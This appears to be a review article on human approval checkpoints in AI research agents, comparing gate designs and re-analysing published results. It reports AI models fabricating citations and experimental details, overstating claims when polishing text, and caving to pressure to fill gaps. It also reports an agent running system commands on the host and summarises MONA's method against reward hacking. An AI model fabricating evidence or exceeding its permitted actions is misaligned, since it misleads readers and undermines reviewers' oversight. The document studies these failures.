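# Human approval checkpoints in AI research-agent systems since 2024

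## What a human checkpoint is and where research agents have them

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps of a research project, using tools such as literature search and code execution. Some of these systems write and run machine learning experiments and then draft the paper. Others propose drugs or biological mechanisms for a laboratory to test. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) covers more than fifty works on automating research from 2022 to 2025 and finds that most systems do well at two or three stages of research and remain immature at the rest. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which includes systems that handle only one stage, provided that the system rather than a person chooses the next action within it.

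Few of these systems run without human involvement. Many stop at set points so that a person can look at the work. The value of each stop depends on what the person sees and what she can do about it.

### One project, stage by stage

In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) tried their system on five sample questions. One that makes a convenient small project is whether image transformers are more or less sensitive to pixel noise than convolutional networks. Both are neural networks that recognise pictures. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates the patches to one another, and a convolutional network slides small filters across it.

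Research starts with a question, which a person always supplies in Agent Laboratory. (The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI, generates its own ideas within a topic.) An agent then searches for papers, reads the abstracts of the top twenty results, opens the promising papers and writes a literature review. The next step is to use the review to form a hypothesis, such as that transformers lose less accuracy as the noise grows, and to design an experiment by choosing the networks, the pictures and the amount of noise. In Agent Laboratory, two agents playing a PhD student and a postdoc do both together, talking until they agree on a plan.

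In the execution stage that follows, agents write code to prepare the data, and a separate module writes the experiment, runs it, and keeps revising it. A language model scores each version from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the plan. In the analysis stage, the student and postdoc agents agree on what the accuracy figures mean. Finally, the system drafts a paper in eight sections and has three simulated referees review it. The student agent then decides whether to finish or go back to an earlier stage.

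Other designers divide the research process into different numbers of stages. Tie and colleagues count six. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use 23 in *AutoResearchClaw*. They first tried twelve, but this put too much into single steps and produced poor intermediate work. They then tried more than thirty, but the system spent too much effort rebuilding context at each step. The number of stages matters because a designer could add a human checkpoint at any boundary between them.

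### Approval, steering and selection

A checkpoint is a set point at which the system stops until a person has reviewed its work. Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall et al.) has one at the end of every subtask when it runs in co-pilot mode. The reviewer reads what the agents produced, such as the literature summary, and either lets them proceed or tells them to repeat the subtask using the reviewer's notes. In autonomous mode, a person supplies the research idea and does not intervene after that.

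At that one stop, the reviewer can both approve the work and steer it. Approval is the decision that the work may go on, and steering is input that changes its content. If she reads the plan for the noise project and says "go ahead", she has approved it; if she asks for blurred pictures as well as noisy ones, she has steered it. Steering doesn't require a stop. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a system that takes a research domain through to a draft paper, a user can propose a hypothesis or ask for an explanation at any point, and the system uses the guidance in its work but doesn't have to wait for it.

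Selection after the run is different because it affects which papers readers see but not how the agent produces them. Suppose the agent works through the noise project twenty times overnight, and in the morning a researcher reads the twenty papers and keeps one. Readers who see only that paper will think better of the system than they should. Ding and colleagues found that for 8 of 24 runnable systems, the authors did not disclose how they had selected results.

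Researchers could describe all of these arrangements in a paper as "human in the loop", along with a fourth in which a researcher types in the question, picks a code template to start from, and leaves the system to run. The arrangements differ in what the human can do about a bug. For example, the code in the noise project might add noise to the pictures that the transformer sees but not to those that the convolutional network sees. The researcher who left the system to run can do nothing about it. A reviewer with a checkpoint after execution can halt the project if she reads the code. A user with a chat window can ask for a fix if she is watching, but the run will not wait for her. The researcher choosing among twenty papers can throw out the ones with the bug, but if the bug is in the shared template, all twenty have it.

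The literature blurs the line between approval checkpoints and other human involvement. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes The AI Scientist and two biomedical research systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, as "still retaining human expert oversight". But in a survey by Ding and colleagues, the human entry points recorded for The AI Scientist are the topic and the template, both of which come before the run starts. The survey reports that 21 of its 24 systems disclose at least one point of human entry, but its codebook counts typing in a topic as well as approving every step. Of the ten systems in its representative table, only two have any per-step human involvement listed: the chemistry agent ChemCrow and a materials platform that predates language-model agents.

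Autonomy labels are no more reliable. A second coder re-rated ten of the systems and agreed with the first on the autonomy level for only half of them, though the second coder read only abstracts and the first read full texts. *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (2026) states that the field lacks a unifying account of how people and AI work together. Checking what the person could have stopped is safer than relying on the label.

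A system may offer checkpoints that a given study never used. *AgentRxiv* (2025), for example, builds on Agent Laboratory and describes its co-pilot mode, but all of its own experiments ran in autonomous mode. A study may also use checkpoints without a person at them. Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of human involvement using scripted interventions, in which guidance written in advance replaced a live reviewer at each stop. They disclose this plainly in an appendix, but the abstract describes the results as "human-in-the-loop". Live reviewers can tire or skim, which scripted guidance does not capture, so this evidence bears on where guidance helps but reveals little about how real reviewers behave.

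Some newer designs also let the software decide when to pause for human feedback. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a semi-autonomous mode in which an agent decides after each research cycle whether to continue or pause. It pauses when, for example, the question has several readings or the possible next steps are incompatible. AutoResearchClaw has an optional mechanism that pauses when the system's estimate of its own uncertainty passes a threshold. This takes less of the reviewer's attention, but the system will probably not pause for human review of an error it is confident about.

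### Before the outcome is known, and after

The timing of an approval changes what it can accomplish. AutoResearchClaw's simplest gated mode stops for approval after literature screening, after experiment design, and at a final quality review. The first two stops come before there are any results, and the last comes after the results are in and the paper is written.

At the design stop on the noise project, the reviewer sees a plan. She might reject it because the transformer is ten times the size of the convolutional network, which would make the comparison unfair. Rejecting it wastes almost no work, since no experiment has run. But she can judge only what is planned, and however careful she is, she cannot find the bug described above because it does not exist yet.

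When a system stops for approval after the analysis, the researcher has the accuracy figures and, if the system shows it to her, the code. She knows much more than she would at a stop before the analysis, but she also knows the result, and it is easier to approve a result she hoped for without checking it closely. The computing time has also been used by then. The timing matters more when a project includes a hazardous laboratory step, because approval after the step cannot prevent it.

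Even a late checkpoint's usefulness depends on what it shows the reviewer. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang (2026) of a coding agent whose human overseers saw only its output. The agent never fully completed a task under that feedback, because different faults in the code can produce the same wrong output and the overseers could not tell which fault was responsible. Giving the feedback access to the code fixed the problem. A reviewer of the noise project who sees only a chart is in the same position.

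Reviewers sometimes know the outcome before the system starts. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on antimicrobial resistance in which researchers gave the system a question that their own group had already answered but not yet published. This is a reasonable way to check whether the system can reach a known answer, but it tells us very little about whether experts who didn't know the answer would have picked the right hypothesis from those the system proposed.

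Approval can also serve as a training signal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting it to earn more reward) scores well by means its designers would not want. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action on the sum r_I + r_A and not on later rewards. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without observing what the action led to, because they find that hacks that take several steps to set up can return once approval depends on outcomes. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. The research agents reviewed here use approval while running, so a reviewer's "yes" lets one project continue but does not change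 the model. AutoResearchClaw comes closest to an exception because it stores feedback from its gates as written lessons and adds them to the prompts of later runs, but it does not retrain any model.

### Where the main systems put people

The table below lists seven systems that recur in discussions of human oversight, three of which need a brief introduction. Schmidgall and colleagues describe Virtual Lab (Swanson and colleagues, 2024) as a team of language-model agents that works alongside a human researcher. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) describe *Robin* as "semi-autonomous". It generates hypotheses, proposes experiments, interprets the results and updates the hypotheses, leaving the physical experiments to the laboratory. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present *Kosmos* as an "AI scientist for autonomous discovery". Experts review its work after its long run ends.

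| System | Field | Who reviews | At which stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Machine learning | An automated reviewer; for version 2, also workshop referees | Finished paper; people enter earlier only to set the topic or template |
| Agent Laboratory | Machine learning | The researcher using it | After every subtask in co-pilot mode; none in autonomous mode |
| Virtual Lab | Design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | A human researcher | During the work, as high-level feedback |
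| Co-Scientist | Mainly biomedicine | The scientists who set the goal, and domain experts | Goal and constraints; chat during the run; curation of hypotheses before laboratory tests |
| Robin | Experimental biology | Laboratory scientists | Between the proposed experiment and the analysis of its data |
| Kosmos | Data analysis in several sciences | Scientists with expertise in the field | Finished report |
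| AutoResearchClaw | Machine learning, with extensions to physics, biology and statistics | The researcher using it; a script in the published tests | From no stops to all 23 stages, depending on the mode |

The rows are not strictly comparable. An entry such as "during the work" may cover anything from one remark to daily supervision. The published overview of Co-Scientist describes goals, chat and expert curation, but no mandatory stop during the run. Gottweis and colleagues say that experts were in the loop for all three of their biomedical validations, which describes who took part but not how many bad hypotheses those experts rejected.

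### What would count as evidence

To learn what human review catches, one needs a log of rejections with the reasons for them, and a way to confirm that the rejected work was faulty. The errors it misses are harder to record, because someone has to go back and look for them in work that a reviewer approved. A list of accept and reject decisions is not enough because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether a reviewer examined an artifact or rubber-stamped it. A reviewer who approved all seven stages of the noise project may have done so because the agent's work was excellent, or may have approved it without reading it.

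Measuring the time that checkpoints take requires two numbers, the hours reviewers spend and the hours the system waits for them. A ten-minute review can delay a run overnight if the request arrives at six in the evening. Liu and colleagues report the number of interventions in each mode, from 0 to 23 in their main table. This count is useful for describing a design but is a poor measure of the time involved, because glancing at a list of search terms and checking a statistical analysis each count as one intervention.

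Evidence of novelty consists of a search of prior work and a replication, or a proof where the subject allows one. A reviewer's rating of an idea as new is an opinion, which is weaker evidence than showing that the result is absent from earlier work and holds up. Only 9 of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded report any method of checking novelty. Laboratory confirmation helps, within limits. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that if selected candidates work in cell or tissue experiments, this supports the claim that the system generated candidates which received such support "in expert-guided settings". Because experts guided the work, nobody can say how much of the success belongs to the system unless the study records what they chose and discarded.

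## Approval after each stage of a project

A stage gate is a checkpoint between two stages. Its designer has to decide what the reviewer sees, which verdicts she can give, where rejected work goes, who can overrule a verdict, and what gets logged. These decisions affect whether faults get fixed, because a reviewer who finds a fault can't have it repaired unless she can send the work back far enough.

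### A gate in an economics project

*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that helps economists build theoretical models. Wrong answers in this field can easily look right. A program can check the algebra, but it can't settle whether a model suits the market it describes or whether its conclusion about who benefits is warranted. Some errors also can't be seen once the paper is finished, because a proof that rests on an unstated assumption about the sign of a term still looks like a proof. The system therefore writes a separate file at every stage, so that someone can inspect each choice while the alternatives are still open.

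A project passes through eleven numbered stages and up to three inserted ones, from the first statement of the puzzle to the skeleton of a manuscript. It also passes through nine quality gates. Each gate is a language model with a checklist for a particular kind of error, such as false claims about the real market, results that follow trivially from the assumptions, or gaps in a proof.

In one test project, Zhu and colleagues asked for a model of nutrition labels in the American candy market and deliberately misdescribed that market as a monopoly. After the stage that checks the institutional facts, the gate returns either PASS or REFRAME. PASS means only that the gate found none of the errors on its checklist. REFRAME halts the run and gives the researcher a report with the reason for the failure, its severity, the stage to which the work should return, and whether she may override the verdict.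 She can confirm the return, override the verdict (if allowed) with a written justification, edit the file herself, or end the run. In this project, the gate rejected the monopoly, the researcher agreed, and the system rebuilt the project around a duopoly (a market with two competing sellers) before it had settled any of the model's basic ingredients.

The gate cannot send work back on its own. Zhu and colleagues reason that a gate built on a language model is prone to the same errors it checks for, so its certificate would only make a mistake look verified. They distrust voting among agents for the same reason. When the system chooses a modelling approach, three agents make proposals, a fourth criticizes them, and the researcher receives the objections unresolved.

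The researcher must also review the work at six scheduled points, regardless of what the gates have found. At the fourth, she chooses the equilibrium concept, which is the rule for what counts as a stable outcome. In a competitive equilibrium, buyers and sellers take prices as given; in a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The system offers six such concepts and will not continue until she has chosen one. Zhu and colleagues emphasize this decision because every later proposition and proof depends on it, so changing it later would invalidate them all. An overstated sentence in the conclusion, by contrast, is easy to correct at any time. Their general rule is to focus the reviewer's attention on decisions whose late reversal would do the most damage. This seems sensible well beyond economics, though they have not tested it against any other placement of the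 review points.

### A gate in a manuscript

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes a system for writing papers in the applied sciences. A human "manuscript owner" decides at each of eight gates, and language models only advise. Every gate has no-pass criteria, conditions that block the work however good it otherwise looks.

| Gate | What the owner decides on | Examples of what blocks it |
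|---|---|---|
| Scope | Topic, journal and field | Undefined journal, unclear field |
| Literature | The set of sources | Missing bibliographic details, unsupported source |
| Method | Description of the method | Unverified implementation detail |
| Evidence | Material behind the claims | Untraceable figure, unsupported number |
| Claims | Each scientific claim | Fabricated result, unmarked inference |
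| Reviewer override | Advice from AI reviewers | Unsupported recommendation, suspected drift in the reviewer |
| Section | A drafted section | Unresolved placeholder, citation gap |
| Final release | The complete manuscript | Unapproved section, incomplete references |

At the claims gate, the owner sees the section's prose along with a model's breakdown of it into individual claims. The model has labelled each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information, and linked it to its evidence. In the noise project, a sentence stating which network lost less accuracy would need a link to the run that produced the figures. The owner can change both the labels and the text. This gives the owner a better view than a finished paper would, provided the model has found all the claims. Jha and colleagues have not measured how often it misses one.

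The owner can approve a whole section, approve it with minor edits, return it to drafting for revision, or reject it, which removes the section or requires a new outline. If an edit made after approval adds a number or a comparison, or restates an assumption as a fact, the changed passage goes through the checks again.

In Paper Pilot, a manuscript's owner may override an AI reviewer, and must do so if, for instance, it has approved an unsupported claim. Nobody can override the owner, so no second person checks her decision if she wants to believe her own result. In the economics system, by contrast, a gate can at least withhold permission for an override.

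The log for each round of drafting lists the inputs, the new claims with their labels and evidence, the AI reviewers' comments, the owner's decision, the changes and the open risks. A later reader can see where the owner disagreed with the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint by Ding and colleagues that readers can't tell from a bare list of approvals whether someone examined the work or rubber-stamped it. But the log doesn't show whether the owner opened the evidence before approving a claim.

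Paper Pilot's design makes stopping at a gate mandatory, but nothing forces the owner or the model to follow that rule. The system is a set of instructions to an ordinary chatbot, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement by prompt may be brittle.

### What these gates have caught

Zhu and colleagues tested their system on five projects. For each, they ran the full gated workflow and also gave the same short request to the underlying model alone. A language model and an economist then compared the manuscripts without knowing which was which. The economist knew the authors but had no part in designing or running the system. Both evaluators preferred the gated manuscript in four projects and the ungated one in the fifth. Mean failure severity, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), was 1.16 with the workflow and 1.58 without it.

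That comparison is weak evidence about the gates in particular, because the full workflow also had a library of standard economic models, staged prompts, optional numerical analysis and more expert input, and it used between 4.6 and 18 times as much of the usage allowance. Any of these could have produced the improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version with only the gates removed, and they say they cannot isolate the effect of any one component.

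The records of individual runs are more useful because they show which check led to which correction. In the candy project, where both evaluators saw the largest improvement, the gates caught two errors. The first was the false monopoly, and the second was a proposition that every informed shopper who switches products gains from a simpler label. The proof gate derived this result again, found it false, and sent it back, and the system rewrote it with a condition on how much attention the label demands. In a project on drug procurement, the proof gate rejected a step in a uniqueness argument, and a search for counterexamples then refuted a claim that the draft had made for all cases. In a third project, on nutrition policy, the numerical stage found that subsidies had appeared better only because a solver had stopped at the wrong point. After the error was fixed, direct transfers performed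 better than subsidies.

These checks can catch real errors, including errors that would have reversed a conclusion. But one planted error, caught once, does not show how often the gates would catch such errors. In each of these cases, software found the problem and the researcher acted afterwards. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often she overrode a gate, or whether she ever found a fault that the gates had passed. Their evidence supports machine checks under human supervision, but does not show that the supervisor notices errors.

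The project that went badly concerned education under China's household registration system. The workflow took a rich account of school quality, credit and barriers to migration and reduced it to a tidy model with a single threshold. Its gates ran and flagged relevant risks, but the worst errors survived. The manuscript had an inconsistent threshold for switching policies and made a claim about welfare without the necessary conditions. The authors at first preferred this manuscript because it was more polished, but both blinded evaluators preferred the messier one. This is a problem for any approval system, because a project that has passed a series of gates tends to look finished, and a reviewer can mistake that for correctness.

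The workflow did not eliminate proof gaps either. The evaluators rated their severity at 2.0 out of 3 with the gates and 2.5 without them. In several projects, the system handled a gap by narrowing the claim and disclosing what remained unproved. That is much better than concealing the gap, but the researcher still has to do the hard work of proving the rest.

In a narrower test with firmer numbers, Jha and colleagues gave a model four real papers and asked for a related-work section on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. The papers didn't cover two of the subtopics, so the correct response was to leave those as gaps. Without special rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, mostly by attaching invented authors or dates to real identifiers. The weaker GPT-4o mini fabricated none, but wrote confident, uncited prose in all 60 cases where the papers didn't cover the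 subtopic. Under a condensed version of Paper Pilot's rules, the two models together produced 168 citations with no fabrications and flagged 88 of 90 gaps.

This is a large effect for a few lines of instruction, and a program scored it by checking the citations against a database, without using a language model as a grader. The test shows that the rules make gaps visible to a manuscript owner, but no human approver took part. An approval gate also depends on whether the owner then looks for the missing source, deletes the passage or approves it anyway, and Jha and colleagues report no user study of this.

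Two of their smaller, preliminary tests suggest where human approval might fail. In the first, they asked the models to make an already approved paragraph more compelling. All 45 revisions made without the rules added a superlative or an unsupported number, or removed a hedge, as did 28 of the 45 made with the rules. If a person approves a text before its final polish, readers may therefore receive a less cautious version than the one approved.

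In the second test, after the model had left placeholders, the user insisted that the editor would not accept them and demanded real citations. Under this pressure, GPT-4o mini filled 26 of 36 gaps, and GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24. Outside a benchmark, the person making that demand is likely to be the manuscript owner, whose judgement the design relies on.

Jha and colleagues also used the system to write their own paper. The published summary covers nine rounds of drafting and lists no rejections. It records the outcome of six rounds as "Drafted" and the owner's input for the related-work section as "Continue command". There may have been nothing to reject, but without a rejection the example cannot show what the gates stop.

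### Agent Laboratory with live users

Schmidgall and colleagues measured what happened when researchers reviewed the work at Agent Laboratory's checkpoints. These checkpoints are much simpler than the two above. The researcher can only approve the subtask just finished or have it repeated with notes. A researcher who sees from the results that the plan was wrong cannot send the system back to the plan. Only the student agent can return to it, once the paper is drafted.

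Each researcher in the study used the system to produce two papers, one on a topic of their own and one on a question chosen from a list of five. The researchers then rated the system and their own papers. Outside researchers rated the same papers using a form modelled on the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Schmidgall and colleagues do not report how many researchers took part in the study, but there appear to have been four. All 28 of the users' average ratings for a single set of topics are multiples of 0.25, as averages of four whole-number scores would be, and the 75% of participants who answered an optional question would be three of four. If so, the study is based on eight papers.

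Users rated the system 4.0 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.5 for usefulness to their research. They gave their own papers an average overall score of 4.13 out of 10, and outside reviewers gave them 4.38. Papers that the system wrote in autonomous mode averaged 3.8 when ten volunteer PhD students reviewed them. The supervised papers therefore scored 0.58 points higher with outside reviewers than the autonomous ones, but about 1.5 points below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024.

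Some of the differences in scores are too small to support any conclusion. Users scored the papers on their own topics 0.25 points higher than those on the set questions, while outsiders favored the set questions by the same margin. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the two groups perceiving the work differently. But each average comes from only four scores, so one person giving one paper one more point would raise it by 0.25.

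Users who supervised the agents rated experimental quality at 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 from readers of the autonomous papers. They also rated usefulness lower, at 3.75 against 4.3. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researcher had in mind. That may well be right, but users also knew what they had asked for and didn't get, while readers saw only what the system did. It is unclear from the ratings whether supervision made the experiments worse or made their faults more obvious.

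Users also asked for better ways to inspect intermediate results, which are what the person at each checkpoint is supposed to approve.

### The comparison with autonomous mode

The co-pilot runs used OpenAI's o1-mini for everything except the literature review, but Schmidgall and colleagues calculated the published gains in the outside reviewers' scores against an average over three models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview). o1-mini alone is a better baseline, and they used it for the users' ratings. The table below applies it to the outside reviewers' scores.

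| Criterion | Co-pilot papers | Autonomous papers, o1-mini | Published difference | Difference from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.75 | 2.3 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 2.38 | 1.7 | +0.48 | +0.68 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.63 | 2.1 | +0.23 | +0.53 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.88 | 2.4 | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.25 | 2.2 | -0.05 | +0.05 |
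| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.13 | 2.2 | +0.03 | -0.07 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 4.38 | 3.8 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The correction shrinks the gain in quality by two fifths and turns the tiny gain in contribution into a tiny loss, but it makes soundness, clarity and presentation look better than in the published figures. Although the mismatch was a mistake in the analysis, it did not inflate the overall gain, which stays the same because o1-mini happened to score exactly the three-model average.

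Compared with either baseline, reviewers found the papers produced with human approval at each stage better written and sounder, but no more important. The checkpoint design may partly explain this. A note such as "include this technique" can fix a weak experiment, but it is poorly suited to making a modest question significant, and the researcher has already supplied the question before the first checkpoint.

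The abstract states that human feedback at each stage "significantly improves the overall quality of research". Readers of a scientific paper will take "significantly" to mean that a statistical test has made chance an unlikely explanation, but Schmidgall and colleagues report no such test and no confidence intervals for this comparison. If each of the eight papers received one outside score, as the averages suggest, the scores total 35 points, and subtracting five points would erase the gain. Half of the co-pilot papers also covered topics that users chose themselves, while all the autonomous papers answered the set questions. The study gives a reason to expect some benefit from stage-by-stage review but is far too small to establish one.

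The test is also old by the standards of the field. All three models date from 2024, and their errors and responses to feedback may differ a good deal from those of the models available in 2026. Two later projects already described do not repeat the test, because AgentRxiv ran its experiments in autonomous mode and AutoResearchClaw used scripted interventions. Zhu and colleagues had a live researcher at the gates and used newer models, but they did not collect her ratings or run the same gates without her.

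### Failures that a person at the gate could stop

Schmidgall and colleagues also list Agent Laboratory's common failures. The list does not come from the co-pilot study, and they do not report which of these failures users caught, but it helps show what a checkpoint at the end of a subtask can achieve in principle.

Some experiments ended with 0% accuracy for every method tested, and the agent ran out of steps without correcting the fault. A person reviewing the results should notice this immediately and have the experiment rerun. Invented details are harder to catch. A paper generated with GPT-4o on the noise question described tuning "the number of reasoning steps" according to "the complexity of the query". The experiment included no such tuning, which makes little sense for an image classifier. A specialist might question the phrase, but she would miss a more plausible invention unless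 she compared the paper with the experiment's code and output.

Other failures leave the reviewer at the end of a stage with no finished work to review. The experiment module often wrote a command that shut down the entire process, and the developers had to detect and remove it. In the literature review, agents tended to request summaries repeatedly until they reached the step limit. That stage had the lowest success rate, between 60% and 80% depending on the model.

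The module also sometimes ran system commands on the host computer. Schmidgall and colleagues saw no harm from this but recommend safeguards. Approval at the end of a stage would come too late to prevent a dangerous command. Preventing one requires restricting what the code may do or asking for permission before it runs.

### Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

Schmidgall and colleagues had both people and automated reviewers score the papers that Agent Laboratory wrote autonomously. The automated reviewers gave an average of 6.1 out of 10, and the people gave 3.8. On the NeurIPS scale, a 6 is a weak accept and a 4 is a borderline reject. Designers may want software to handle approvals if human review takes time, but an automated reviewer that approved anything scoring at least as high as the average accepted NeurIPS paper would have let the average Agent Laboratory paper through.

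Subtracting 2.3 points from every automated score would not solve the problem, because the automated reviewers ranked the three models in the opposite order from people. People scored o1-preview's papers highest, at 4.0, followed by o1-mini's at 3.8 and GPT-4o's at 3.5. The automated reviewers gave them 5.9, 6.0 and 6.2, respectively. The differences are small and three models are very few, but a gate needs to separate better work from worse, and there is no evidence here that a gate based on automated scores could.

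Schmidgall and colleagues adapted the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist, whose developers had tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR. It matched the accept-or-reject decisions with 65% accuracy, against 66% for human reviewers. Those were ordinary conference submissions, whereas Agent Laboratory's writing module uses this kind of reviewer to score its drafts as it revises them. Its finished papers had therefore already been selected for features that such a reviewer rewards, which probably explains part of the gap. The same problem would arise at any gate that applies a test the agent has already used to revise its work.

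The evidence from 2026 is a little more favourable to automated judgement. In the economics study, the language model and the human economist agreed on which manuscript was better in all five pairs, although their exact severity scores differed. Five pairs is a small sample, and choosing the better of two manuscripts is easier than deciding whether a single piece of work is good enough to continue, which is what a reviewer at a gate usually has to do.

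## How many checkpoints, and where

Zhu and colleagues scheduled stops at the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, but they did not test any other arrangement. In a comparison published in May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw, their system for machine learning research, on ten topics under seven schedules of human involvement, ranging from none to a stop after every stage. The schedule with guidance at six chosen stages scored well above the one with stops at all 23. The researchers conclude that targeted input at a few important decisions works better than either full autonomy or step-by-step oversight.

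These are the scripted runs described earlier, with no live reviewer at any checkpoint, so they can't show whether a researcher reading the agent's output would have found a fault and given the same advice. Each schedule was run only once on each of the ten topics, and the paper's text and tables disagree about the number of interventions.

### The stages and the schedules

AutoResearchClaw divides a project into 23 stages in eight phases.

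| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Scoping | 1 topic and goal; 2 breakdown into questions |
| Literature | 3 search strategy; 4 collection; 5 screening; 6 extraction of findings |
| Synthesis | 7 gaps in the literature; 8 hypotheses |
| Design | 9 experiment design; 10 code; 11 time and computing estimates |
| Execution | 12 experiment run; 13 repair and refinement |
| Analysis | 14 analysis of results; 15 decision to proceed, refine or change direction |
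| Writing | 16 outline; 17 draft; 18 simulated peer review; 19 revision |
| Finalization | 20 quality gate; 21 lessons for later runs; 22 export; 23 citation check |

Much of the checking is automatic. When the system forms hypotheses, one agent proposes bold ideas, another checks whether the available computer can test them, and a third looks for weaknesses. A similar group of agents debates the results. The system then decides, without a person, whether to write the paper, adjust the experiment or go back and form new hypotheses.

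The Full-Auto schedule has no human input. Gate-Only stops at literature screening, experiment design and the quality gate. CoPilot stops at those three stages as well as at the hypotheses, the analysis of results and the draft. Liu and colleagues split CoPilot in two to compare early guidance with late guidance. Pre-Experiment keeps the stops at screening, hypotheses and design, and Post-Experiment keeps those at analysis, draft and quality gate. Thorough stops at the eight phase boundaries, and Step-by-Step stops at every stage.

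Thorough has more stops than CoPilot, but they have hardly any in common. If a boundary means the last stage of a phase, they share only the stop at the hypotheses. A low score for Thorough therefore doesn't show that eight stops are too many, since the placement of the stops could also explain it.

A live user can do more than the test scripts did. According to AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, a user can approve the output at a checkpoint, edit it, discuss it with the model, add guidance for any stage, or reject the output and return to an earlier stage. The published description of the test mentions guidance and approvals but no rejections.

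The co-pilot mode that users get may also differ from the one tested. AutoResearchClaw's guide lists pauses at fifteen of the 23 stages in this mode, but elsewhere it lists about fifteen stages as automatic. Neither figure matches the six pauses in the paper.

### Letting the system decide when to stop

CoPilot also includes SmartPause, an uncertainty-based mechanism that adds stops to the fixed ones. It adjusts its threshold based on the researcher's past decisions, pausing more often at stages where she frequently overrides CoPilot and letting through those she nearly always approves. According to the guide, a low quality score can also trigger a pause, and the threshold is lower for important stages such as experiment design.

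A system that learns from approvals which checkpoints to drop can make rubber-stamping worse. If a busy researcher approves the statistical analysis in five projects without checking it carefully, the system learns to stop showing it to her. Her record of approvals then appears to justify removing the checkpoint, even though it only reflects her lack of time.

The agent in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* pauses both when the way forward is unclear and when the hypothesis looks well supported and further work seems to add little. The second kind of pause lets a person examine a conclusion that the system treats as settled, which a rule based only on uncertainty would not allow.

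Any such rule depends on the software recognizing when it needs help. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests this by measuring whether agents notice missing, ambiguous or conflicting information that they can't resolve alone and ask a targeted question about it. Most benchmarks supply complete instructions, so an agent that would silently guess can score as well as one that would ask. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately, since they never ran CoPilot without it. They also had no live reviewers, so SmartPause had no real approval history to learn from.

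### The ten-topic comparison

In the table below, a paper counts as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The second and third columns and the published acceptance rates come from Liu and colleagues. The other two columns are recalculations that include the failed runs.

| Schedule (stages covered) | Valid runs | Mean quality, valid runs | Mean with failures as 0 | Published acceptance | Accepted, all ten topics |
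|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto (none) | 8/10 | 4.03 | 3.22 | 25.0% | 2/10 |
| Gate-Only (5, 9, 20) | 10/10 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5/10 |
| CoPilot (5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20) | 8/10 | 7.27 | 5.82 | 87.5% | 7/10 |
| Thorough (phase boundaries) | 7/10 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 42.9% | 3/10 |
| Step-by-Step (all 23) | 10/10 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5/10 |
| Pre-Experiment (5, 8, 9) | 8/10 | 4.28 | 3.42 | 37.5% | 3/10 |
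| Post-Experiment (14, 17, 20) | 6/10 | 5.08 | 3.05 | 50.0% | 3/10 |

The published rates leave out invalid runs, which makes schedules that fail often look better than they are. CoPilot's 87.5% is seven acceptable papers out of eight valid runs, and its rate over all ten topics is 70%. Post-Experiment and Gate-Only both have a published rate of 50%, but Post-Experiment produced three acceptable papers and Gate-Only produced five. Invalid runs should be counted because someone starting a project wants to know how likely she is to end up with a usable paper.

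The same choice affects the mean scores. In a separate test on physics, biology and statistics, Liu and colleagues counted failed runs as zero. Doing so here cuts CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step from 2.08 points to 0.63. Zero is a harsh score, since most of these runs failed because the system rightly refused to write a paper without usable data. But much of CoPilot's lead depends on how one scores the two topics it failed to finish.

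CoPilot finished eight of the ten topics, and easier topics do not explain its higher scores. On those eight, it beat Step-by-Step by 2.16 points, slightly more than the difference between their overall means. Step-by-Step finished all ten, so it must have averaged about 5.1 on those eight and about 5.5 on the other two.

Chance is harder to rule out. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good, a gap at least as large as seven acceptances to five would occur about 65% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The probability is about 7% for CoPilot's seven against Full-Auto's two. The differences in mean quality may be stronger evidence, but the paper reports no significance test for them and gives individual scores for only one topic.

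The text also calls Gate-Only the only schedule with ten valid runs, although Step-by-Step had ten too. An appendix includes finance and reinforcement learning among the ten topics, but neither is among the first ten in the benchmark's list. These smaller errors may not affect the results, but they make the experiment hard to reconstruct.

### What scripted guidance leaves out

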